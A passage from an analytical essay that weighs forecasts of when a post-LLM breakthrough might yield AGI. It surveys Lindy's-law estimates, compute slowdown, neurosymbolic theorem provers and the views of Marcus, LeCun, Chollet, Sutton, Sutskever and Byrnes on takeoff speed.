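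Alexander's defence of the estimate fits the steady rate better, though. He considers the objection that easy discoveries come first, which should make each new paradigm harder to find, but answers that fields also gain researchers, and that the two effects usually keep the interval between advances roughly constant. The number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace, and AI systems will soon add to it, so he expects faster progress than Lindy's law predicts and calls the law "a useful upper bound".

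This upper bound applies only to the wait for the next advance of a given size, which might not be the advance that reaches AGI. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has bet that somebody will find a new architecture "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs", an older design for handling text. He could be right even if the new architecture made LLMs much cheaper but still left them without whatever Ruthenis and Byrnes think they lack. If transformer-sized advances came at a steady rate and each had an even chance of being the one that reaches AGI, the average wait would double to 18 years.

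Another reader of *A Bear Case* pointed out that AGI might need several breakthroughs. The next table shows how this would change the dates. All the rows assume a steady rate, and the last one uses invented numbers.

| Assumption | Before 2030 | In the 2030s | 2040 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough, nine years on average | 33% | 45% | 22% |
| Each breakthrough has an even chance of being the right one | 18% | 35% | 47% |
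| Two breakthroughs in sequence, nine years each on average | 6% | 38% | 55% |
| Five smaller ideas in sequence, two years each on average | 4% | 77% | 19% |

Needing two breakthroughs cuts the chance of success before 2030 from 33% to 6%, which removes most of the urgency from Alexander's argument. The last row is closest to the explanation in the comments on *A Bear Case*, which relies on a count of ideas and their sizes. A sum of several short waits varies less, relative to its length, than one long wait, so counting ideas can produce a confident forecast for the 2030s. But the forecaster has to know how many ideas are missing and how long each takes to find. Someone who expected five ideas at four years each would put most of the probability after 2040. Ruthenis's dates depend on his count being right, and he hasn't published a list of the ideas.

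### When companies start looking

All these models assume that the search for new methods proceeds at its own pace. Alexander's second argument, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, is that the search depends on whether LLMs keep improving with more computing power. He writes that new paradigms have mattered in the past because they let scaling continue after an older method had stopped benefiting from it. LLMs still benefit, so the leading laboratories have no reason to risk their money on anything else. If LLMs stop improving, he expects "a few months of confusion" while the laboratories try out proposals they already have.

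On this view, the date of the breakthrough depends mainly on when LLMs stall. There is some sign that researchers have moved away from new designs. One trader in a prediction market on the transformer's future sold his bet against it because he expected researchers to mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on better reinforcement learning. If few people have been looking since 2017, the nine years without a successor are weaker evidence that successors are hard to find.

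But the argument only works if one of the existing proposals is the right one. A laboratory can test an existing idea in a few months, but if none of them works, somebody has to invent another, and nobody knows how long that will take. Alexander's few months and his nine-year median are estimates of different things, and a forecaster who thinks the right idea doesn't exist yet should not use the shorter one.

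Forecasts also depend on how long it would take to turn the idea into AGI. One sceptic of early AGI argued in 2025 that even if somebody found the right approach soon, it was extremely unlikely to become a working system within seven years. A reader replied that in 2018 LLMs had been little more than a paper or two, and that anyone who had predicted their progress by 2025 would have sounded absurd. By then there were about 40,000 papers on LLMs, and they were solving unseen problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

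The sceptic answered that those seven years had not produced AGI. Most people who expect LLMs to get there soon think they need another two to seven years, for a total of 9 to 14. This is a fair reply, and the forecast depends heavily on the delay. If every new idea needs exactly seven years to become AGI, Alexander's rule with *a* = 9 gives no chance of AGI from a new idea before 2030, a 42% chance in the 2030s and a 58% chance later. With a delay of 14 years, no idea found after May 2026 could produce AGI before 2040. Alexander expects a shorter delay than the transformer had, because companies have already built the computing power.

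### Byrnes's range and the computation of a human lifetime

Byrnes, writing in 2025, gives a wider range than Ruthenis, "probably 5 to 25 years", which means 2030 to 2050. The 2030s make up about half of that range, so spreading the probability evenly would give the decade at most about 50%, and less because "probably" leaves some chance of a date outside the range.

A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* asked why anyone who doubts LLMs should expect a replacement even that soon. LLMs' success made people think AGI was close. If LLMs fizzle out, the reader argued, that success no longer shows that AGI is one insight away. Neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm for intelligence, if there is one. The reader thought Byrnes's view of LLMs should bring "a big sigh of relief".

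Another commenter replied with an argument based on the price of computing. Suppose a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10²³ operations between birth and adulthood. A learning algorithm as good as the brain's could then produce intelligence with the same number of operations. In 2025 a training run of that size cost about $200,000, and the commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. A small company or university group could then afford to try many different algorithms at that scale, and larger companies could run far bigger experiments. If AGI arrives around the time such experiments become cheap, it should arrive about now.

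The result depends mostly on how much computation the brain does, which nobody knows well. Over thirty years, 3 × 10²³ operations comes to about 3 × 10¹⁴ a second, but another common figure for the brain is 10¹⁸ a second. At 2025 prices, the higher figure would raise the cost of one lifetime-sized run from $200,000 to about $600 million, which only the largest companies could afford.

Cheap computing also doesn't supply the algorithm. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly seventy human lifetimes of computation on the lower estimate, and by 2024 the largest runs had reached about a thousand. None of these runs produced AGI, but they all trained LLMs, so they don't show what a better algorithm would do with the same amount of computation. A 2020 model of AI timelines used the human lifetime as one of six biological benchmarks for the computation a transformative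 system would need, and its author put most of the weight on the other five.

The commenter thought that the lifetime argument alone did not justify putting the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%, but that also counting LLMs would raise it, partly because a new paradigm could build on them. For comparison, Alexander's rule gives 53% over ten years if the breakthrough is modeled on the transformer and 38% if it is modeled on deep learning. The lifetime argument gives reason to think that researchers in the next decade can try things that earlier ones could not, but it doesn't show how many things they will have to try.

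### Slower growth in computing power after about 2030

If new levels of computing power make new discoveries possible, how quickly companies reach those levels should affect when the breakthrough comes. Vladimir Nesov calculates in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that this pace will slow sharply. Between GPT-4's training system in 2022 and one planned for 2026 in Abilene, Texas, the computing power of a leading system grows about 160 times, or 3.55 times a year. Better chips account for only part of that growth, increasing the computing a dollar buys by about 1.4 times a year. The rest comes from companies spending more.

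Spending cannot keep rising at that rate. A leading training system cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and the one in Abilene should cost $22–28 billion. If the trend continued, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible. In 2030 it would cost $770 billion, which he thinks companies could not pay unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once spending levels off, computing power for training would grow only 1.4-fold a year. It would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

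Others have reached similar conclusions in other ways. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time needed to build the capacity. On current trends a laboratory would own a trillion dollars' worth of computing power by about 2030, but the longer lead times would delay that until about 2035. Epoch AI adds that the slowdown mostly affects a laboratory's total computing power, and that training runs may keep growing quickly for a while by using a larger share of it. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power in about 2028 and gives this as one reason AGI might come late.

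Replies to *Slowdown After 2028* mostly disputed the size and timing of the slowdown. One commenter expected chip production to keep growing even if investment levelled off, so that computing power would grow about 1.56 times a year instead of 1.4. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years instead of 22. Another commenter pointed out that research lags behind computing power, because people take time to learn how to use larger systems and to run out of ideas that work on existing ones. This commenter expected that if growth in computing power slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be visibly slower until 2031 or 2032.

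This argument makes a breakthrough in the 2030s less likely. As a simple illustration, suppose the yearly chance of a breakthrough is one in nine and falls in proportion as growth in computing power slows. If that growth slows by a factor of 3.7 at the start of 2030, the chance that the breakthrough comes in the 2030s falls from 45% to 17%. If the slowdown comes two years later, the chance is 25%. The breakthrough is then most likely in the years just before the slowdown, and if it hasn't come by then, the wait could be very long.

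A LessWrong forecaster who reasons roughly like this assigns about 10 percentage points of probability to AGI arriving in each year from 2027 to 2032, notably less per year from 2032 to 2038, and less again after that, with a median of 2032 or 2033. Most of this probability comes from unknown breakthroughs and surprising results from scale. Some breakthroughs would follow quickly once enough computing power existed, while others would take years because people would first have to invent new concepts. The forecaster adds that if AGI has not arrived by 2035–2045, changing attitudes could make a lasting ban more likely, which would further lower the chances of AGI in later years.

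The slowdown matters a lot if breakthroughs come mostly from running experiments at scales nobody could reach before, but much less if they come from people thinking about the problem. In that case it could even help by pushing companies to look for alternatives, as Alexander expects. Nesov also expects natural text to run out at around the same time. A large, efficiently designed model of 2026 would ideally train on about 400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Common Crawl, a very large public collection of web pages, held about 240 trillion before 2023, even unfiltered. Humans learn from vastly less, and a shortage of text would give companies a strong commercial reason to find out how, though it would not guarantee that they succeed by any particular year.

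### A survey of researchers, and dates for AGI

People who doubt LLMs can point to a survey of AI researchers by AAAI (2025), an AI scientific society, in which 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that the sample was 475 people, of whom 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies. Over 60% also saw an important role for symbolic methods in any system that approached human-like reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

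The question was whether scaling up current AI approaches, not just LLMs, would lead to AGI. People often shorten the main result to "three quarters of experts think LLMs won't reach AGI", but a researcher who expected LLMs to reach AGI after someone added a good long-term memory could truthfully have answered "unlikely". The answers also date from before March 2025, and many people in the field have changed their minds about LLMs since then.

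The question did not cover timing either. A researcher who thinks that scaling will fail might expect the missing idea next year or next century, and would count towards the 76% either way. The survey is evidence for the first step in Ruthenis's forecast but has almost no bearing on the second.

Other forecasts give dates for AGI rather than for a breakthrough. In *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander puts a 25% chance on AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He bases the dates largely on how quickly existing AI has been improving, and gives the possibility that existing AI is fundamentally unsuitable as a reason AGI might come later.

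Each of these dates combines futures in which LLMs are enough with futures in which they are not, so none of them can be used as the date of a breakthrough. If someone gives a 60% chance that LLMs reach AGI by 2032, and otherwise expects AGI to require a breakthrough with a median date of 2045, their overall median for AGI is before 2032, but Ruthenis's forecast depends on the 2045 date. The AGI date and the breakthrough date can also move in opposite directions. If LLM progress stalled tomorrow, most people would expect AGI later, while the breakthrough might come sooner because companies would start looking for one.

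Champions of particular methods sometimes give dates for their own approach, but they have an obvious interest in early ones.

### Bets on the transformer

A few forecasting questions are directly about a successor to the transformer. The best known comes from a wager between AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Traders in Manifold's prediction market on the wager, *Is attention all you need?*, have put the chance at 64%. Forecasters on Metaculus who answered a nearly identical question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024), are much more confident. Their estimate rose from 90% with 16 participants to 98% with 19.

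The Manifold market *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* has stood at 15%. Alexander's rule gives almost the same probability for a transformer-sized advance by the start of 2028. The agreement means little, because the market had only six traders and a new design would need time to become dominant after its invention.

The wording of these questions makes them a poor guide to when Ruthenis's breakthrough will come. "Transformer-like" could cover many successors, because some of the best-known rivals are mathematically close to attention. The transformer side could therefore win Frankle and Rush's wager even if a new design had fixed the gaps that doubters complain about. Conversely, a more efficient architecture could take over every language benchmark without bringing AGI any closer, while the kind of algorithm Byrnes has in mind might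 not appear on a language benchmark at all until it was already very capable. It would be more useful to ask when a system that doesn't learn mainly by predicting human text will first outperform the best LLM at long, unfamiliar work.

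## Neurosymbolic systems and other candidates

Ruthenis gave one example of what the breakthrough might be: a neurosymbolic system, which combines a neural network with explicit rules. Google DeepMind has built several of these for mathematics and published how they work, which provides some evidence of what such systems can do and whether they could replace LLMs. Other well-known critics of LLMs are pursuing different methods, and several of them expect nothing like the catastrophe that Ruthenis predicts.

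### AlphaGeometry

Proofs in olympiad geometry often depend on adding something to the diagram that is not in the problem statement. For instance, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, it helps to mark the midpoint of the third side and join it to the opposite corner. The two halves then match in all three sides, so their angles match too. A program with a list of geometric rules can work out everything that follows from the points already in a diagram. But it could add infinitely many points, and the rules don't help it choose among them.

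Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, gave this choice to a language model and left the deduction to a rule-following program called the symbolic engine. In their system, AlphaGeometry, the engine first derives every statement it can from the premises. If the theorem is not among them, the model proposes a new point and the engine tries again with the larger diagram. This repeats until the engine reaches the theorem or the system runs out of attempts. The model can suggest a useless point, but it can't introduce a false step because the engine makes every deduction.

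Few human geometry proofs are in a form that a machine can check, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own. They sampled nearly a billion random sets of premises, ran the engine on them, and traced each conclusion back to the premises it needed. When a proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the conclusion, they moved that point from the premises into the proof, as an example of a useful addition. This gave them about 100 million theorems with proofs, some 9 million of which included such additions. The language model learned only from these theorems and proofs.

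They tested the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

| Method | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine, with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| Engine, with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

GPT-4, a general LLM of that time, helped the formal engine solve only one more problem, while the specially trained model helped it solve eleven more.

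Later work attributed more of the success to symbolic methods. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) found that a fully symbolic system built around Wu's method, which turns geometry into algebra, solved 21 of the same 30 problems. Wu's method also solved two that AlphaGeometry had missed, so the two methods together solved 27. According to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a system called HAGeo reaches gold-medal level using fixed heuristics instead of a neural network to decide which points to add.

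Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, raised AlphaGeometry's success rate on 25 years of IMO geometry problems from 54% to 84%. Part of the gain came from people extending the system's formal language, which increased the share of problems it could express from 66% to 88%. This human work matters more for the forecast than the score does, because AlphaGeometry cannot represent problems outside geometry, and even within geometry it depends on a language and rules that people wrote.

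### AlphaProof

AlphaProof covers much more of mathematics and learns from its own successes. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which is built around Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Users prove theorems in Lean with short instructions called tactics, each of which changes what is left to prove. For example, to show that there is always a prime number larger than *n*, a good first step is to name the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Lean carries out valid tactics and rejects invalid ones.

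At each point in a proof, a neural network takes what is left to prove and suggests tactics, along with an estimate of how many more steps the proof needs. A search program tries the tactics in Lean, mostly exploring the branches that seem closest to completion. When Lean accepts a finished proof, its steps become training data, so the network suggests better tactics and later searches need fewer attempts.

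The network first learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs. It then practised on formal problems. People had written far too few of these in Lean, so a version of Google's LLM Gemini translated about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal ones. Many translations changed the meaning, but this did little harm, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. This stage took the equivalent of about 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

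AlphaProof can also train while working on a very hard problem, by generating many variants of it, such as simpler cases, and practising on those. It solved 33.2% of past non-geometry IMO problems with two chip-minutes per problem, 43.7% with 12 chip-hours of search and 58.3% with 500 chip-days of this extra training. Results varied by subject, from 75.7% in number theory to 20.3% in combinatorics (counting and arrangement).

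At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. But experts had first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days.

AlphaProof is a successor to LLMs only in a limited sense. Its network is a transformer that was first trained to predict text, and an LLM wrote its practice problems. It adds a source of correction that doesn't depend on human judgement. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that competition problems draw on a fixed library of known concepts, while research mathematics also requires inventing new ones.

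### LLMs with a proof checker

General-purpose models soon caught up. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) recounts that Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model achieved gold-medal results at the 2025 IMO with proofs written in ordinary language. Each solved five of the six problems. Specialised provers also kept improving. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists one, Harmonic's Aristotle, that performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems, and two others that solved all 12 problems from that year's Putnam competition for undergraduates.

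Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaProof Nexus, gave general LLMs a much larger role. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes how agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro revise a shared pool of unfinished proofs and use AlphaProof to fill individual gaps.

Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), a group mostly at Meta, then tested whether all this machinery was necessary. In *h1*, they put general LLMs in a simple loop. The model edits a Lean file, Lean returns any errors, and after a failed submission the model summarises what it has learned and continues. It gets no instructions on how to divide up the problem. AlphaProof had solved 50 of 100 research conjectures with known solutions. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive LLM, matched that in the simple loop for less than an estimated $0.30 per problem and solved 64 when allowed about $5. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78.

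GPT-5.6 Sol also solved all six problems from the 2026 IMO and settled eight of 236 conjectures listed as open. On five other open problems, the simple loop did better than the full AlphaProof Nexus and cost less when both used the same LLM, though five is a small sample. Some of the models may have seen informal solutions to the 100 conjectures in training, but that can't explain the eight results on open conjectures unless the list was out of date.

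Moalla and colleagues relate this to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 claim that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that depend on human knowledge of a subject. In this case, general LLMs overtook a purpose-built hybrid in about two years, and they did so by using its most valuable component, the proof checker, as a tool. Other candidates for the breakthrough could also turn out to work best as tools for LLMs, in which case they would improve LLMs without replacing them.

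Lean can check a proof, but not whether the theorem was translated into Lean correctly. Whoever translated the Poincaré conjecture, a famous theorem long known to be true, left out a condition, and Moalla and colleagues' system produced a short, correct disproof of the faulty version.

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture, reports second-hand that Claude finished translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a project that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had begun in 2024 with several years of funding. Claude reportedly took eleven days and wrote about 14 million lines. If accurate, the report would show that an LLM with a checker can stay on course through a very long task, but not that it can find such a proof, since mathematicians had known this one for decades.

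### Gary Marcus's case for hybrids

Marcus has argued for hybrids for about 25 years. His case begins with a weakness he found in neural networks in the 1990s, which he described to the physicist Brian Greene in the World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*. He trained a network to copy binary numbers, using only numbers that ended in the same digit. It could then copy most new numbers with that ending, but it failed on numbers with the other ending because the last digit had never varied in training. A person would have learned the rule "copy the input" and applied it to any input.

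He thinks today's much larger networks have the same weakness, but that it is harder to see because their training data covers more cases. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he argues that LLMs still have trouble with planning, reasoning and generalisation. He wants to combine neural networks, which would recognise patterns, with classical AI techniques, which would make up for what the networks lack. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus similarly argue that scaling is not enough.

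In 2022 Jacob Browning, a philosopher who works on AI, and LeCun replied to Marcus in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*. They accepted that human-like AI has to manipulate symbols, but argued that a network can learn to do so from examples, much as children learn long multiplication at school. They thought this ability comes in degrees. When prompted for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, the image generator DALL-E sometimes drew a pink beagle, which they took as a sign that the skill was still developing. They also warned that a built-in symbolic module would force all reasoning through a bottleneck, and noted that researchers had tried hybrids since the 1980s without great success.

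Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, answered that he had never denied that networks might learn to handle symbols. He had called this unlikely in 2001, and thought something still undiscovered might have to be built into them first. He cited experiments in which infants picked up abstract patterns and applied them to new examples, long before anyone taught them arithmetic. He also complained that Browning and LeCun defined hybrids too narrowly, because he counted a network that learns to use symbols as a hybrid too.

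Some of the evidence since then favours Browning and LeCun. In 2022 Marcus pointed out that Google's Minerva, a model trained for mathematics, struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. By 2025, LLMs were writing IMO proofs, which require long chains of exact reasoning, in ordinary language and with no formal engine to correct them. *Whither Symbols?* (2025) finds that modern networks show three properties that researchers had traditionally taken as evidence of symbols in the human mind. One is the ability to produce new forms. For example, a model that had seen the word "Brazil" produced "Brazilianisms".

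This does not prove that the networks are reliable, and their unreliability was always a large part of Marcus's complaint. But if networks can learn to manipulate symbols well enough, a lack of built-in symbols no longer explains why LLMs should stall before AGI. Browning and LeCun did not think that scaling alone would be enough, so their disagreement with Marcus was mainly about which new ideas AI needed.

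### Whether LLM agents already count

More recently, Marcus has claimed that the hybrids have arrived. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he writes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has at its core a large set of if-then rules with 486 branch points. He calls this classical symbolic AI and says that Claude Code is better because of it, not because of scaling. He also counts AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry and any chatbot that runs code as hybrids. Browning and LeCun had already dismissed as "semantics" the question of whether a network is a hybrid because it needs code to run.

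Ruthenis's forecast depends on what "neurosymbolic" means. If a network with some ordinary code around it counts, the breakthrough he gave as an example had happened by January 2024, and it did not kill anyone within a year. He presumably meant something stricter, because in the same post he dismissed most of the software that people were building around LLMs. The label covers at least four arrangements.

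| Role of the symbols | Example | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code organises the LLM's work | The if-then rules in Claude Code | In commercial use |
| The LLM writes code or proofs, and a separate program runs or checks them | The simple loop with Lean | In wide use |
| Automatically checked results train the network | AlphaProof, and reasoning models trained on mathematics and code | Routine |
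| Explicit symbols are part of how the system learns and reasons about any subject | Marcus's more ambitious proposals | No general system that rivals the best LLMs |

Only the last of these would still be a breakthrough. The others are already part of how companies build and use LLMs, so further progress with them would be evidence against the claim that LLMs are about to stall.

Researchers can also test Marcus's explanation of Claude Code's success by changing the model and the surrounding software separately. Moalla and colleagues did both. With the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, their loop solved seven of the 12 Putnam problems from 2025, while another system built on Claude Code solved four with its ordinary-language prover turned off. With the same loop, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed a limit of $25 per problem to solve 66 of the 100 research conjectures, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol needed a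 limit of less than $9 to solve as many.

So the software matters, as Marcus says, but so does the model. The software that did best contained less human guidance about how to reason. It gave the LLM quick access to Lean and let it choose its own approach, which is closer to what Sutton would have predicted than to what Marcus would. This result comes from mathematics, where Lean can check every step, and detailed rules may help more where work is harder to check.

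### Marcus's predictions

Marcus predicted in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (July 2024) that generative AI "will soon flame out", although he did not expect it to disappear completely. More than two years later this looks wrong, at least as a prediction about what the models can do. His predictions for 2025 went better. He counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct, but he did the scoring himself, and some of his verdicts, such as that agents were not reliable, depend on the standard applied.

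Marcus predicted that work on neurosymbolic AI and world models would increase in 2026, and that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. Neither is a forecast of when a hybrid would reach AGI. He therefore supports the claim that LLMs will fall short, but gives almost no support to a breakthrough in the 2030s or a rapid takeoff. In a 2023 essay, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he was less worried about superintelligence in the near term than about unreliable AI in wide use.

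The other leading critics of LLMs mostly reject his remedy. Scientific American reports that IBM backs neurosymbolic methods as a path to AGI, but that LeCun considers them "incompatible" with how neural networks learn. Sutton told the same reporter that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake".

### LeCun's world models

LeCun wants AI to learn how the world behaves, largely from video. A system that predicts video pixel by pixel uses much of its capacity on details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed predicting an abstract representation of the video instead. Neural networks turn the visible and hidden parts of a video into lists of numbers, and a predictor is trained to compute the hidden part's numbers from the visible part's. Because the system doesn't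 have to reproduce the pixels, its representation can leave out the leaves and still include a moving car. The training method has to prevent the networks from producing the same numbers for every video, which would make the prediction trivial.

A robot can use such a model to plan by predicting the results of many possible actions and carrying out the one whose result comes closest to its goal. Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta demonstrated this in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. The model could then control robot arms in two laboratories where it had not trained, picking up objects and putting them down elsewhere.

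Learning from so little robot data is impressive, but moving objects around a table is a narrow skill, and the experiment does not show that a world model can outdo an LLM at general reasoning. The same team also connected V-JEPA 2 to an LLM to answer questions about videos. This is another rival method that has become an LLM component, although LeCun hopes to replace LLMs. He has since left Meta and is executive chairman of a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*).

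LeCun rejects both the sudden takeoff and the catastrophe. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade, probably much longer, and would come gradually rather than as a single event. When the *Wall Street Journal* asked him later that year whether AI would soon become powerful enough to endanger people, he dismissed the idea in crude terms. He argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can give a system fixed objectives and guardrails. In his 2022 design, a hard-wired module computes the system's "discomfort", and the system acts to reduce it.

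Byrnes objected in a 2023 post that LeCun had not explained how to write a discomfort module that would keep a very capable system safe. Both expect something other than an LLM to reach human level, plan with a learned model of the world and pursue built-in drives. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to choose those drives. LeCun treats it as ordinary engineering, while Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to do it.

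### François Chollet's program synthesis

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that a high score on a familiar task may reflect only extensive practice. He favours program synthesis, in which a system searches for a short program that explains a few examples. In an early ARC puzzle, the examples are pairs of coloured grids and the program might be "fill every closed shape with yellow". A correct program works on any new grid, which is the kind of generalisation Marcus's network failed to achieve.

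The difficulty is the number of possible programs. With 100 basic operations, there are 10²⁰ ten-step programs. If a neural network could narrow the choice to three plausible operations at each step, about 59,000 programs would remain, and a computer could try them all. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the company Ndea in 2025 to develop this combination of neural networks and program search. The method is neurosymbolic in a fairly strict sense, because the system learns the program itself.

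LLMs have turned out to be good at narrowing the search for programs. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each ARC puzzle and kept those that fitted the examples. This solved about half of a public test set, far more than GPT-4o could by answering directly. The method is program synthesis with an LLM proposing the programs. LLMs have also improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3. A separate program-synthesis system would have to outdo them on unfamiliar problems to count as their successor.

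Chollet has put AGI at around 2030, close to the early end of Ruthenis's range, but he does not expect an intelligence explosion to follow. In a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings as well as on the brain, so a better brain alone would bring only limited gains. He also pointed out that science already improves its own tools. The number of scientists and the resources they use have grown exponentially, yet in his view progress has been roughly linear, because each advance makes the next one harder and coordination takes more effort. The comparison is open to doubt, since adding scientists is different from making every scientist faster and more capable. Still, Chollet's position shows that someone can expect a breakthrough beyond today's LLMs soon without expecting a takeoff in under a year.

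### Learning from experience

Sutton objects to LLMs for almost the opposite reason to Marcus. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he argued that an LLM learns what a person would say, but not what happens in the world as a result of its own actions. In his view, it has no real goal, so its ordinary use provides no measure of whether it did well. He wants an agent that acts, observes the result and keeps learning for as long as it runs.

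David Silver, who led the development of Google DeepMind's game-playing systems, wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) with Sutton. They propose agents that learn over months or years from measurable results, such as a health assistant that tracks a user's sleep and adjusts its advice. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which Silver also co-authored. It is the strongest published result for this approach, and it beat the LLMs of its time at formal proofs. But it learned in an environment where Lean could check proofs with certainty within moments. Giving health advice or running a company produces slow and ambiguous results, and learning from them is much of the open problem.

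AlphaProof also started from a network trained on text, which suggests that learning from experience could build on LLMs as easily as replace them. Silver has since left to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the approach more directly.

Silver and Sutton suggest that having to wait for real-world results could naturally slow AI self-improvement. An agent can play millions of games in a day, but it has to wait for the results of a drug trial. This delay would not apply to anything an agent could learn from mathematics, programming or simulation, and AI research consists largely of programming and experiments on computers.

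Sutton has given a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030 and 50% by 2040. He has argued since at least 2023 that AI will probably succeed humans as the leading form of intelligence and that people should prepare for this without fear. He disagrees with Ruthenis about values as well as facts, because he does not treat the loss of human control as a disaster in itself.

Ilya Sutskever comes closest to the forecast. He co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, which he set up in 2024. He told Patel in November 2025 that progress through scaling was giving way to a period of research, because LLMs generalise far worse than people do. He expected a system that could learn as well as a person, and then go beyond that, in 5 to 20 years (between 2030 and 2045). He indicated that he had ideas for building one but declined to describe them, so outsiders cannot judge whether they would replace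 LLMs or extend them.

Sutskever compares this system to a very able teenager who knows little at first but can learn any job. Many copies could learn different jobs at the same time and, unlike people, combine what they had learned. He thought very rapid economic growth might follow, though he was unsure how rapid and expected some countries' rules to slow it. In 2023, while still at OpenAI, he and his colleague Jan Leike wrote that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing that risk should be a global priority. But he has not said that everyone would die by default within a year, and he founded his company on the premise that people can make superintelligence safe.

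## Steven Byrnes's case for a takeoff of two years or less

LeCun and Chollet hope for something better than LLMs without expecting a sudden takeoff, and Ruthenis declined to argue for the takeoff he predicted. Byrnes does argue for one, in *Foom & Doom 1*, which he posted in June 2025. ("Foom" is slang for an AI shooting from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time.) He doesn't expect to win over sceptical readers, but he wants to show that the story hangs together. It goes roughly like this:

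1. The human brain, and above all its cortex, runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet.
2. An AI built on such an algorithm would need very little computing power, about a thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.
3. The AI could not get a head start by imitating human text, so most of the work would go into making it useful at all.
4. Therefore, once it does something that LLMs can't, researchers will need only 0 to 30 more person-years to reach superintelligence, which will take between zero and two years.

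Fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work in two years. Byrnes contrasts this with the millions of person-years needed to cross the same gap in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence. At the low end of his range, a single training run takes the AI past both points, perhaps within one week. He introduces both ranges with "I dunno", so they seem meant as a rough indication of how little work he thinks would remain.

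Byrnes's upper limit of two years is twice Ruthenis's. If the probability were spread evenly over Byrnes's range, the chance of superintelligence within the first year would be only 50%, so someone could accept his whole argument and still doubt Ruthenis's one-year timeline.

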